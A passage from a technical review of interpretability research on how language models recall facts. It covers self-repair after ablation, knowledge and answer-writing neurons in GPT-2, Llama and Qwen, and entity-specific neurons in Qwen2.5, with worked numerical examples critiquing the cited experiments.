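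Part of the repair required no response from any later attention or MLP layer. Before the model compares its final vector with the vocabulary, a normalization step divides the vector by a measure of its size. Removing a component usually makes the vector smaller, so dividing by the new size makes all the remaining contributions larger. If r is the old size divided by the new one:

change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × direct effect

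Suppose "Dublin" has a logit of 15, the direct effect is −0.5 and r is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so normalization has restored more than half of the loss. But the rescaling also raises the logits of other answers. If "Cork" has a logit of 10, the lead of "Dublin" falls from 5 to 4.59, compared with 4.5 without the rescaling, so normalization has restored less than a fifth of the lost lead.

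Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) attribute at most 4.5 percent of the compensation in their experiments to normalization. Ahmad and colleagues measured the difference between two answers' logits, which may explain part of the gap, though they also intervened in a different way.

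Repair may also be weaker in larger models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*) gave six Pythia models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They removed enough of the heads that find the name "Mary" in the sentence to take away about 0.8 of its lead over "John". Then they repeated the ablation while holding selected later heads at their normal output, so those heads could not compensate.

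| Model size (weights) | Direct contribution removed | Fall in the lead | Fall with selected later heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, the lead rose slightly. In the largest, about two thirds of the removed contribution was still missing at the output, although the later heads prevented a bigger loss. The task was to copy a name from the prompt, so facts learned in training may behave differently. The 70 percent measured in Chinchilla is not directly comparable, because it came from ablating whole layers and measuring a single logit.

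### Backups that look irrelevant

Some backups may have no visible effect until another component fails. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for such backups in GPT-2 Small, again using sentences with two names. Removing the three main heads that produce the right name lowered that name's lead over the other by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them along with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together.

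Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component if the experimenter measures each one only in the intact model. Both have no effect when removed, and their activations and gradients can also be the same. They therefore score each candidate by how much its importance grows:

growth = size of its effect with the main heads removed − size of its effect with them present

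This score ranked a known backup above another head about 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage didn't reveal the same backups, so the growth wasn't just a response to any large disturbance.

The search for knowledge neurons has the same problem, because it scores each layer while all the others are intact. If a neuron in layer 10 became active only after a neuron in layer 8 was zeroed, the search would miss it. An experimenter who zeroed the layer 8 neuron might then find that recall survived, without knowing why.

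### Stepping in or holding back less

A later component can restore an answer by starting to support it or by suppressing it less. Rushing and Nanda traced some cases of reduced suppression to individual neurons. Suppose an attention head adds 1 to the logit of "Dublin" and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. If the head is removed, the neuron no longer subtracts 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

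They found such neurons in the last MLPs of several models. In Llama 7B, the most important of the layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10 percent of a chosen head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases they examined. However, the neurons involved changed with the prompt. In one small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair more than 16 percent of the time.

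Layers also commonly oppose each other when nothing has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. MLPs do most of the reversing. The next layer opposed a layer's output more strongly when the researchers scaled that output up, and less strongly when they scaled it down. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so the repair in GPT-2 must have other causes.

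Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that self-repair in general is the release of opposition that was there all along. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion weights whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried more than half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers changed this signal gradually and measured the contribution of 81 later units, which were neurons or combinations of neurons. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a straight line:

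contribution = baseline + γ × λ

Here λ is the strength of the signal. It is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the signal favors neither verdict, and −1 when the signal has the value for the opposite verdict. Of the 68 units, 52 had a negative γ, which means they work against the signal. A backup that stayed inactive until the signal disappeared would produce a sudden bend instead of a straight line.

This is good evidence that much of the compensation in this task is continuous. It's weaker evidence about recall in general, because judging a statement differs from completing one, and the researchers chose units that promote or suppress words related to truth. The result also counts somewhat against the idea of dormant backups in GPT-2 Small, where Ahmad and colleagues tested ten later heads and found that seven followed the line, all seven opposing the signal in the normal run.

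On their scale, zeroing can also do more than remove information. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart, so the neutral value is the midpoint, 2. Zeroing the neuron on the true statement sets λ to −2, which pushes toward "false" more strongly than a false statement normally does.

### Zeroing the highest-scoring neurons in GPT-2

Balogh studied the last MLP of GPT-2 Small, where no later attention or MLP layer can compensate. For each of 20 factual prompts, Balogh used the attribution method behind knowledge neurons to select the 20 highest-scoring of the layer's 3,072 neurons. On average, 7.3 of those 20 belonged to a group of 27 that Balogh had identified from their behavior on ordinary Wikipedia text, compared with 0.18 expected from random selection.

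The 27 neurons seem to have general functions. Seven are each active on 79 to 91 percent of tokens. Five push the model toward very common words such as "the" and "in", ten mainly suppress unsuitable candidates, and five respond to boundaries such as the end of a paragraph. Balogh acknowledges that the comparison with chance exaggerates the overlap, because both the method and the group favor influential neurons. The recurrence of the same neurons across unrelated facts is more convincing.

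Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. The probability rose on 17 prompts (by as much as 24.3 points), barely changed on two, and fell by 2.1 points on one. Ablating attention heads lowered the probability by 1.4 points on average.

Balogh also copied the activations of the top 20 neurons from a prompt about one country's capital into a prompt about another's. If the neurons encoded the first country's capital, the probability of that capital should have risen in the second prompt. In all five pairs, it changed by less than 0.02 percentage points. Copying activations gives more direct evidence of what the neurons encode than zeroing them does, but five pairs are very few.

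Balogh also tested whether the rest of the layer held the answers. For 160 factual prompts, Balogh added up the contributions of the other neurons (about 3,040), starting with the strongest signals. The right answer reached the top ten for none of the 15 capitals and for 18 prompts overall, mostly ones whose wording left little choice, such as "300,000 km per", which calls for "second".

### How a high score can go with a harmful effect

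The simplest explanation would be that the ranking ignored the sign of the scores. In the earlier example, neuron C made "Dublin" less likely and scored −0.131, while A and B scored 0.197 each. A ranking by magnitude could select C as well as A and B, and zeroing a set with enough neurons like C would make the answer more likely. Balogh doesn't say whether the top 20 could include neurons with negative scores, which Dai and colleagues excluded.

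A neuron with a positive score can still hurt the answer, because integrated gradients averages its influence over intermediate activations that the model doesn't normally produce. Suppose neuron G adds 4 to the log-odds of "Dublin" when neuron H is off and subtracts 2 when H is fully on, with its effect changing steadily in between. As both neurons rise together from zero, G's influence averages +1, so its score, computed on log-odds, would be positive. But H is fully on in the normal run, so zeroing G raises the log-odds by 2.

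Neurons in the same layer can't change one another's activations, so in the last MLP an interaction like this would have to come from the final normalization or from competition between words. For example, a neuron that raises the score of "Dublin" by 1 and the score of "the" by 3 helps "Dublin" while the closest alternative is "Cork", but hurts it once the closest alternative is "the".

As with neurons A and B, removing neurons together can also change a probability by much more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the logit of "the" is 5 higher than that of "Dublin", and two neurons each add 3 to the logit of "the". If these are the only two possible words, "Dublin" has a probability of 0.7 percent. Zeroing one of the neurons raises it to 12 percent, and zeroing both raises it to 73 percent. A few such neurons among the 20 could outweigh the rest, even if most of the rest supported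 the right answer. Zeroing the neurons one at a time, and then the positive and negative scorers separately, would show whether this happened.

Normalization could produce the same kind of result. Suppose the lead of "Dublin" is 100 before the final division and the divisor is 20, which gives a lead of 5. If the 20 neurons supply 10 of the 100 but also make the vector much larger, zeroing them might leave a lead of 90 and a divisor of 15. The lead after division would then rise to 6, even though the neurons' contributions favored "Dublin". Similarly, Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing a head that supported the right token in the last layer of a small Pythia model could raise that token's logit.

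Some of Balogh's neurons are known to work through normalization. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, identified neurons that barely favor any word over another but make the final vector larger. Normalization then divides by this larger size, which shrinks all the logits and lowers the model's confidence, usually without changing its top answer. Four of the neurons they highlighted in GPT-2 Small (584, 2123, 2378 and 2910) are among Balogh's 27. Removing such a neuron should make a correct leading answer more probable.

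A neuron that lowers the probability of a model's correct answers can still reduce its average loss. Suppose a model chooses between two words and is right 90 percent of the time. If it always gives its choice a probability of 0.99, its average loss is about 0.47. If it gives 0.90 instead, the average is about 0.33, because the rare mistakes add much less to the loss. Stolfo and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2, where neuron 2378 slightly increased the loss when the model was right and reduced it when the model was confidently wrong.

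This can explain only part of Balogh's result. Of the four neurons, only 2910 is among the eight that scored highly on nearly every factual prompt. Also, lower confidence reduces an answer's probability only if that answer is already a leading candidate, and GPT-2 Small often doesn't rank the right answer that high. For a prompt ending in "France is", for example, Balogh lists "Paris" fifth.

In such cases, competition from common words may matter more. Zeroing neurons that promote "the" or "a" would make a city name more likely, the opposite of what happened without neuron D in the earlier example. Comparing "Paris" with "Rome" as well as with "the" would show whether the ablation helped GPT-2 predict the right city or just made it more likely to name a city.

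### Whether these neurons route information

Balogh interprets the neurons as "routing" rather than storing facts. On this view, attention has already brought the fact into the residual stream, and the last MLP controls how much to alter the prediction. Changing the neurons can therefore change the prediction even if they don't contain the fact.

Results on ordinary text partly support this. The last MLP raised the probability of the actual next token by an average of 18.7 percentage points when none of the seven frequently active neurons was on, but lowered it by 2.0 points when all seven were on. Zeroing the other 20 neurons in the group increased perplexity by 2.1 percent, so they help on ordinary text overall even if they hurt many factual completions.

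But the evidence better supports the more modest claim that many of the high-scoring neurons make general adjustments to the output. "Routing" suggests a switch that sends information along one path or another, and the experiments don't demonstrate one. Balogh compares the neuron that best indicates which mode the layer is in to a vote counter whose removal doesn't change the result of the election.

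Even this claim doesn't cover all the neurons that Balogh zeroed, since on average nearly 13 of each prompt's top 20 were outside the group of 27. Balogh didn't zero the neurons inside and outside that group separately, or report a comparison with random neurons. The drop after ablating attention heads also doesn't show that attention stores the facts, because attention may be carrying information that earlier MLPs added at the subject's position. Balogh accepts that MLPs in the middle layers can promote correct answers.

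The result comes from 20 prompts and one layer of a model with only 124 million weights. Balogh's companion paper, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026), found no comparable pattern in layer 11 of GPT-2 Medium or Large, and suggests that small models may develop it because they have few neurons. But layer 11 may have been the wrong layer to test, since Balogh expects the pattern in a model's final layer and these models have 24 and 36 layers.

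Balogh also leaves open whether the neurons that Dai and colleagues found in BERT store facts. Zeroing those neurons made the right answer less likely, so on average they supported it. Repeating Balogh's copying test on them would help show whether they carry a particular fact or support every answer of that type equally.

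## Neurons that write the answer in Llama and Qwen models

The last MLP of GPT-2 Small contains neurons that suppress the right answer. In larger models, removing a few late neurons whose output vectors promote the right answer can almost eliminate it. This is the strongest evidence from simply removing neurons that a model needs a small group of them to give an answer. It's less clear that these neurons store the fact, because they may only output an answer that earlier layers have already found.

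### Choosing neurons by their output

Geva and colleagues, in their work on key-value memories, compared a neuron's output vector with the vocabulary, a method also known as projection. The top tokens in this projection are the ones the neuron promotes when its activation is positive. For example, *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2023) describes a neuron in GPT-2 Large whose top tokens include "Chile", "Finland", "Ireland" and "Norway".

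A projection ignores how active the neuron is on a particular prompt. Yu and Ananiadou therefore prefer a score that measures how much the neuron raises the answer's log-probability. Let h be the residual stream just before the MLP adds its output, and av the neuron's activation times its output vector:

score = log p(answer | h + av) − log p(answer | h)

Here p is the probability the answer would have if the model compared the vector with the vocabulary at that point. A neuron that raises the probability from 2 to 3 percent scores 0.41, while one that raises it from 60 to 61 percent scores 0.02, although the plain increase is the same. The logarithm gives more weight to neurons in the middle layers, where the answer's probability is still low. In Llama 7B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31, scoring by the logarithm selected neurons from layers 17 to 31, while scoring by the plain increase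 selected them only from layers 23 to 31.

Like the score that Pan and colleagues used for editing, this one covers only direct effects.

### Removing ten neurons, then 300

Yu and Ananiadou used quiz questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colors, numbers or months. For Llama 7B, they kept 3,141 sentences where the right answer ranked among the top ten tokens and above every other word of its type. They then chose ten MLP neurons for each sentence, set their weights to zero and reran the model.

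They measured the answer's position by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1/rank. When an answer drops from first to fourth place, its reciprocal rank falls from 1 to 0.25.

| How they chose the ten neurons | Mean reciprocal rank | Average probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 0.551 | 21.5% |
| Increase in log-probability | 0.312 | 9.2% |
| Activation × 1/(answer's rank in the projection) | 0.389 | 13.0% |
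| 1/(answer's rank in the projection) | 0.493 | 18.1% |
| Size of activation | 0.529 | 22.9% |
| Length of output vector | 0.549 | 21.3% |

Removing ten of the model's 352,256 MLP neurons more than halved the answer's average probability. Removing the ten most active neurons instead barely changed the answer's rank and slightly raised its probability, so the loss of a large signal doesn't explain the first drop.

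These averages don't show how often the model lost an answer it would have given. Every answer started in the top ten, so a mean reciprocal rank of 0.551 implies that at most half of them ranked first. Any token that ranked above the right answer was of a different type, such as "the". The removal may therefore have let more such tokens rank above "Dublin" without bringing "Paris" any closer to it, as removing neuron D does in the earlier example.

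The larger removal did far more damage. For each sentence, Yu and Ananiadou removed 100 MLP neurons and 200 attention neurons, which are units inside attention heads that also add fixed vectors. The mean reciprocal rank fell by 96.9 percent, to about 0.017, and the probability fell by 99.6 percent. At that mean reciprocal rank, at most about 2 percent of the answers could still rank first. Removing random neurons lowered the two measures by only 0.22 and 0.14 percent. Random neurons are a weak control, but the gap is so large that recall almost certainly depends on at least some of the chosen neurons.

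However, the chosen neurons supply only a small part of the support for the answer. On questions about capitals, the positive scores of all MLP neurons in Llama added up to 77.6, of which the top 100 neurons contributed 6.3. Negative scores canceled most of the 77.6, leaving a net total of 5.1. Removing the top 100 seems to change the answer because the positive and negative scores of thousands of neurons nearly cancel out. A larger set of weaker neurons might be just as necessary.

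### Twenty-seven neurons for "basketball"

Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied the same score to Alibaba's Qwen3-8B in *ACE*, a study of how to edit facts that a model uses in multi-step reasoning. For the prompt "Tim Duncan plays the sport of", they selected 27 neurons whose top vocabulary tokens included the correct one. With these neurons removed, the model answered correctly in 3.2 percent of 1,000 sampled trials. When they instead removed 27 high-scoring neurons that didn't promote the right word, accuracy was 59.4 percent.

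Yang and colleagues don't report the intact model's accuracy on this prompt, so the size of the total loss is uncertain. Qwen3-8B answered 99.17 percent of their multi-step test questions correctly, but they had selected those questions because the model could answer them. Removing the word-promoting neurons lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by 3.8 more than the control did, a large difference.

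All 1,000 trials used the same prompt, so they give a precise estimate of how often the damaged model outputs "basketball" for that prompt, but no information about other athletes or other facts.

The control neurons may also have been weaker. One neuron in layer 29, whose top tokens are mostly forms of "basket" and "basketball", scored 1.15. Two other important neurons, with unrelated top tokens such as "fire" and "information", scored 0.47 and 0.44. If the two groups of 27 differed in the same way, part of the gap in accuracy came from the strength of the neurons rather than the words they promote.

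In a broader test, Yang and colleagues zeroed the 1 percent of neurons that mattered most for related types of question, such as those about nationalities and capitals. Accuracy on these questions fell by more than 90 percent, while zeroing random neurons in Qwen3-8B reduced it by 8.19 percent. Because the selected neurons affect a whole class of questions, they are unlikely to be specific to single facts.

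### Questions answered with a letter

A model can also show that it has a fact without producing the answer word. In *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025) gave Llama 2 7B multiple-choice questions and told it to output only the letter of the right option. They shuffled the options between versions of each question, so a neuron that promotes "B" could not consistently help the model choose the right option.

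They scored neurons with integrated gradients, then multiplied each score by a factor that penalizes neurons found for many questions:

factor = log(number of questions / (number for which the neuron appears + 1))

With 552 questions, the factor is 5.6 for a neuron that appears once and 1.7 for one that appears 100 times. They also discarded any neuron found for more than 30 percent of questions. Some of these neurons promoted option letters, punctuation and common words such as "and". This left an average of 12.9 neurons per question on school subjects and 15.2 in a second set of questions, written in six languages, about facts such as birthplaces.

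The specificity ratio in the table is the average change in the right answer's probability on the neurons' own questions, divided by the change on unrelated questions. The last two columns show how often zeroing the neurons changed whether the model was right.

| Neurons zeroed | Specificity ratio, school subjects | Specificity ratio, six languages | Outcome changed, school subjects | Outcome changed, six languages |
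|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the new method | 5.6 | 36.0 | 18.2% | 24.8% |
| Chosen by the method of Dai and colleagues | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.8% | 16.0% |
| Random | 0.55 | 1.0 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

On school subjects, the neurons found by the older method affected answers to unrelated questions as much as answers to the questions they were found for, which suggests that many of them had general functions. The neurons found by the new method were much more specific. But zeroing them left the outcome unchanged for at least three quarters of the questions, so by this test they usually weren't necessary.

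The unrelated questions came from other fields, so a neuron that matters for a chemistry question could serve chemistry in general. The results give some reason to suspect this. The neurons for any two school subjects overlapped by 35 to 49 percent. Chen, Dejl and Toni also pooled the neurons for each subject and used their activity to predict the right options on new questions. The predictions were correct for 96 percent of biology questions, the same as the model's own answers, and for 67 percent of chemistry questions, against the model's 71 percent. Neurons that each held one fact would be unlikely to help with facts that weren't used to select them.

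The format also makes the task easier. A model may pick "Dublin" from a list even if it wouldn't produce the name without one.

### Writing a word and holding an association

The projection describes what a neuron adds, but not what activates it. Suppose a neuron responds to "Ireland" and "capital" together and then promotes "Dublin". This neuron connects the question to the answer, as in the key-value picture of MLPs, so it holds the association. Another neuron might promote "Dublin" in response to a signal for Dublin that earlier layers produced. The two neurons could have identical output vectors, and removing either could make the model lose the answer.

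*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) likens neurons that only produce the word to motor neurons, which carry out movements selected elsewhere in the nervous system. It suggests that late MLPs convert concepts into tokens. To name the Eiffel Tower, for example, a model may have to produce "E", "iff", "el" and " Tower" in turn. But these neurons are hard to distinguish from ones that merely recognize the start of a familiar phrase and continue it.

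Some of the neurons that Yu and Ananiadou found look more like neurons that produce words than neurons that store facts. Attention layers in the middle and upper part of the model contributed heavily to activating the late MLP neurons, and several also raised the answer's score directly. The answer had therefore probably begun to emerge before the MLP neurons responded. Some of the neurons also recurred across facts, and a neuron that supports many different capitals can't by itself link Ireland to Dublin. In Llama, 18 neurons ranked in the top 300 for more than half of the questions about capitals, and 95 did for more than half of those about months.

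Neurons that don't promote the answer word can be just as necessary. Yu and Ananiadou also looked for "query neurons", earlier MLP neurons that help activate the attention neurons promoting the answer. Zeroing 1,000 of them per sentence lowered the answer's probability in Llama by 95 percent, compared with 1.1 percent for random neurons. Few of the query neurons had top tokens related to the answer. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-J depends on query neurons in a similar way when questions require two steps. Removing 100 query neurons reduced performance by 46.2 percent in layer 16 and by 61.9 percent in layer 18, and the interventions cut the number of active answer-promoting neurons in layers 17 to 19 from 77 to 17. The association could be in these earlier neurons, in attention, or in the neurons Yona and colleagues looked for, which are tied to the subject of the question.

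Arora and colleagues separated several of these roles in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Three neurons in layers 30 and 31 promoted "Austin". One of them had the automatically generated description "words ending in 'un'", which is unrelated to Texas. Neurons in layers 6 and 21 represented Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas neurons, the model still named a state capital, but for a different state. They chose a multiplier between −4 and 4 for each group, so these results show that the neurons influence the answer but may not show that the model needs them.

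They also found a neuron in layer 23 that was active in mentions of state capitals. They scaled this neuron only by multipliers from 0 to 2, which don't reverse its signal. This switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 questions. If the switch happened at a multiplier of zero, as seems likely, the neuron was necessary for most of these answers. Yet it can't hold all the separate links between states and their capitals, because it plays the same role in questions about different states.

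### Other facts with the same answer

Checking other facts with the same answer would help separate the two roles, but Yu and Ananiadou, Yang and colleagues, and Chen, Dejl and Toni don't do this. The closest experiment is on the baseball neuron in Pythia-2.8b, which promoted the same answer for many players.

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, made the opposite comparison, using questions that share a topic but have different answers. They searched Llama 2 7B for output vectors whose top tokens clearly described one topic. For example, a vector in layer 20 promoted "Harry", "Hog", "Ministry" and "wand". They added random noise to each of 130 such vectors and asked the model about that topic and five others. They kept the 105 vectors where the noise substantially changed answers about the topic but answers about the others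 stayed similar.

This is evidence that one neuron can influence several facts about Harry Potter, including the names of his friends and his author. But the test added noise to the neuron's output vector instead of removing the neuron, so it can't show that the neuron is needed to recall those facts. The comparison with other topics is also a weak test, because noise in the output vector has little effect when the neuron is nearly inactive.

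A direct test of the 27 "basketball" neurons would remove them and then give the model prompts such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and "The NBA is a league for", along with a sentence where it only has to repeat "basketball" from earlier in the text. If the model could no longer produce the word in any of these cases, the neurons would be needed to produce the word, and the result would not be evidence that they store the fact about Duncan. If the model lost only that fact, they would be much better candidates for storing it.

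The test should measure log-odds as well as lost answers. Suppose a neuron adds 3 to the log-odds of "basketball" on every prompt. If the intact model's log-odds are 2 for Duncan and 6 for Jordan, removing the neuron lowers them to −1 and 3. The model loses only the answer about Duncan, even though the neuron contributes equally to both.

If the model could still pick the letter for basketball in a multiple-choice question about Duncan after losing the 27 neurons, it would have kept the association but lost the ability to produce the word. This may be common, because a model can have several ways to retrieve a fact. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) looked for the smallest sets of layers that could process a subject and still recover the answer in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. For most facts, at least one alternative set of layers also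 worked. If these sets rely on the same late neurons to produce the word, removing those neurons could block an answer that the model can retrieve in several ways.

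## Single neurons for people and places in Qwen2.5

Neurons that promote "basketball" or "Austin" act near the end of the computation, but Yona and colleagues searched near the beginning, for MLP neurons that identify the subject of a question. In April 2026 they reported that Qwen2.5-7B has neurons in its first few layers that each respond to one entity (a named person, place or thing), whatever the question about it. Switching one on often let the model answer questions that didn't name the entity, which is good evidence that a single neuron can signal who or what a question is about. Reversing such a neuron's signal made the model fail on questions about its entity, but this is much weaker evidence that the model needs the neuron.

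Yona and colleagues call these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, which began as a joke. According to Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* (2025), the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told students in 1969 about an imaginary surgeon who erased all of a patient's memories of their mother by deleting one brain cell. Yona and colleagues attempt something similar in Qwen2.5.

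### Ranking neurons by consistency

The 200 entities came from PopQA, a collection of questions about entities of varying popularity. Yona and colleagues chose popular ones: 82 places, 48 people, 6 organizations and 64 others, mainly titles of films, series and songs. They gave the model phrases of the form "The owner of Paris" or "The history of Paris" and recorded every MLP neuron's activation at the name. To find out what was normal for each neuron, they also recorded its activations on 399 unrelated statements, which gave an average μ and a standard deviation σ. The score of a neuron with activation a is then:

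z = (a − μ) / σ

stability = (average z across phrases)² / (standard deviation of z across phrases)

A neuron scores high if the name shifts its activation far from the usual level, and by about the same amount in every phrase. The neuron with the highest score becomes the candidate entity cell. Unlike the search for knowledge neurons, this search doesn't use the model's answer. It is meant to find neurons that encode a subject, and later tests measure their influence.

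The ranking used only two phrases per entity, which makes the standard deviation unreliable. Suppose one neuron has z values of 10 and 12, and another has 6.0 and 6.1. The first scores 11² / 1 = 121 and the second scores 6.05² / 0.05 = 732, although the second responds far less strongly to the name. Among the model's roughly 530,000 MLP neurons, some will have nearly equal z values for two phrases by chance. Such coincidences should disappear when the weights change slightly, as they did when the model was trained further to follow instructions. But in the resulting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same search picked the same neuron for 190 of the 200 entities.

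The top neuron in Qwen2.5-7B was in layers 0 to 5 for 99 percent of the entities, although those six layers contain 21 percent of the model's MLP neurons. The two exceptions were "Power" and "Saw", which are also ordinary words.

Part of this concentration may come from the score, which rewards consistency. In the first layers, attention has had few chances to mix the rest of the phrase into the vector at "Paris", so activations there should differ less between "owner" and "history". The score will therefore tend to favor those layers. This effect can't be the whole explanation, because the same score picked deeper and more scattered neurons in models from other developers.

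### Reversing the Obama neuron

The top neuron for Barack Obama is number 10941 in layer 2. Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by factors from 1, which changes nothing, down to −3. At −3, the model's retention of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while retention for a control entity, Donald Trump, was still 0.996. They ran the same kind of check on all 200 neurons. To pass, a neuron also had to be in an early layer, and the intervention could not cause a general breakdown of the model's output. The 131 neurons that passed included those for Dublin and Paris, but not those for China and Mark Twain.

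Yona and colleagues conclude that the neurons are "functionally necessary" for recall in this procedure. But a model can lose an answer at a multiplier of −3 and still give it at zero, when the neuron is silent, as neuron A in the Dublin example illustrates. Their series of multipliers passes through zero, but they report no figure for it.

A rough calculation shows how much the missing figure matters. Suppose that the answer's probability is normally 0.90, that retention is the share of this probability that remains, and that each step in the multiplier lowers the log-odds by the same amount.

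| Multiplier | Log-odds of the answer | Probability | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 2.20 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0 (silent) | 1.13 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| −1 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| −2 | −1.01 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| −3 | −2.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

On these assumptions, the model would no longer give its answer at −3 but would still give it by a wide margin with the neuron switched off. The real curve may look very different, because a signal from layer 2 passes through 25 more layers before it affects the output. Switching the neuron off could do almost none or almost all of the damage seen at −3.

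### A case where removal did nothing

In an earlier experiment, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, studied autoencoder features, which are combinations of neurons, in two of Google's small Gemma models. One feature responded to text about evolution and natural selection. They asked the model a multiple-choice question about antibiotic resistance in bats, which activated this feature, and measured the effect of holding the feature at different values, from removing it to reversing it.

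With the feature set to zero, the model still gave the right option a probability above 0.99, and little changed down to −5. The right option's probability began to fall between −10 and −15, and by about −20 the model gave a wrong option a probability above 0.99. The feature's highest activation in the sampled text was 10.88, so making the model confidently choose a wrong option took a negative value about twice that size. Whether the feature seems necessary or irrelevant therefore depends on whether an experiment sets it to −20 or to zero.

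The result doesn't carry over directly to entity cells, since a feature of the residual stream in layer 9 differs from a neuron in layer 2. But it does show that reversing a feature can make the model lose the answer completely even when removing that feature does not.

Farrell and colleagues also tested whether it mattered which vector they subtracted. Whenever one of their chosen features became active, they subtracted the vector of a randomly chosen feature instead of the feature's own. This suppressed the biology answers far less in the newer Gemma model, but in the older one random vectors worked about as well as the real ones. Much of the damage in the older model therefore came from subtracting a large vector when a chosen feature was active, whatever the vector represented.

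### Why the control entity barely changed

The control entity does not resolve this worry. Reversing the Obama neuron left recall of facts about Trump almost unchanged, but multiplication changes an active neuron much more than an inactive one. Suppose the Obama neuron has an activation of 10 at "Obama" and 0.1 at "Trump". Multiplying by −3 changes the activation by 40 at "Obama" (from 10 to −30) and by only 0.4 at "Trump" (from 0.1 to −0.3). The intervention on the control is a hundred times smaller, so the model would still recall facts about Trump even if the neuron's output were pure noise.

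The comparison therefore confirms that the neuron responds selectively to Obama, the property the search had selected it for. It doesn't show whether the neuron's normal signal contributes to answers about him. A better control would reverse other neurons in layer 2 that are equally active at "Obama" and have output vectors of similar length. If that also wiped out the answers, the entity cell would have no special role in the damage. If it didn't, the entity cell's output vector would matter, and setting the cell's activation to zero would then show whether the model depends on it.

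### Putting a name back with one neuron

The second test used questions with the name removed. For each of the 131 neurons that had passed the reversal check, Yona and colleagues took two PopQA questions about the entity and replaced its name with "X", as in "Where was X born?" They then intervened at the position of "X", in the layer that contains the entity's neuron:

1. They set all the MLP activations in the layer to their average over many entities, so that the model had a signal for an entity but not for a particular one.
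2. They changed the activation of the one neuron to a value based on its normal response to the real name.

The new value was:

new activation = average + α × (normal value for this entity − average)

With α at 1, the neuron gets exactly the activation that the real name would have produced.

The model normally answered 109 of the 262 questions correctly. On these, injecting the right neuron succeeded for about 69 questions (63.3 percent). Injecting another entity's neuron succeeded for about 2 (1.8 percent), as did setting the layer to the average without any further change.

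Yona and colleagues tried nine values of α for each entity, from 1 to 200, and reported the best. They acknowledge that this may make the result look too good and suggest repeating the test with one fixed value. Choosing the best α can't easily explain a gap this wide, but it affects what the test shows, because the chosen value can be very large. If a neuron's activation is normally 10 above the average, an α of 200 raises it by 2,000, far outside the range that the later layers normally receive. A neuron that needs such a boost can steer the model toward an entity, but its ordinary signal may be too weak to do so.

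All the tested neurons had passed a filter for influence on answers about their entity, so 63.3 percent isn't an estimate for the top neurons of all 200 entities. Across the 131 entities, including those whose questions the model normally got wrong, 74 met a separate criterion with one neuron and 75 with five. That criterion required the answer to regain at least 30 percent of its normal probability and to beat both controls by a margin. The 30 percent threshold is lenient, since an answer with a normal probability of 0.60 needs to reach only 0.18. But adding four more neurons raised the count by only one, which suggests that where the method works, one neuron produces nearly all of the effect.

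The count of 109 out of 262 may also limit what the reversal check can show, because the check seems to have used the same two questions per entity. As with the knowledge neurons in BERT, the check can't show that a neuron is needed for recall where the model was already wrong.

An injected neuron might also make words associated with an entity more likely regardless of the question. If the Madrid neuron makes "Spain" more likely everywhere, it will appear to help the model recall which country Madrid is in. Yona and colleagues mention this priming as a limitation of scoring only the first token. Asking several different questions with the same neuron switched on would reveal priming, because the same few words would become more likely each time. With an identity signal, the model should instead produce a birthplace for one question and an occupation for another.

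### What the neurons respond to

Yona and colleagues repeated the search with other forms of some names. Most misspellings and rewordings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron. "FBI" and the agency's full name also shared a neuron, as did "Paris" written in several languages and scripts. These forms have few tokens in common, so the neurons can't simply be responding to one piece of text. The model apparently connects different forms of a name to one entity by layer 1 or 2.

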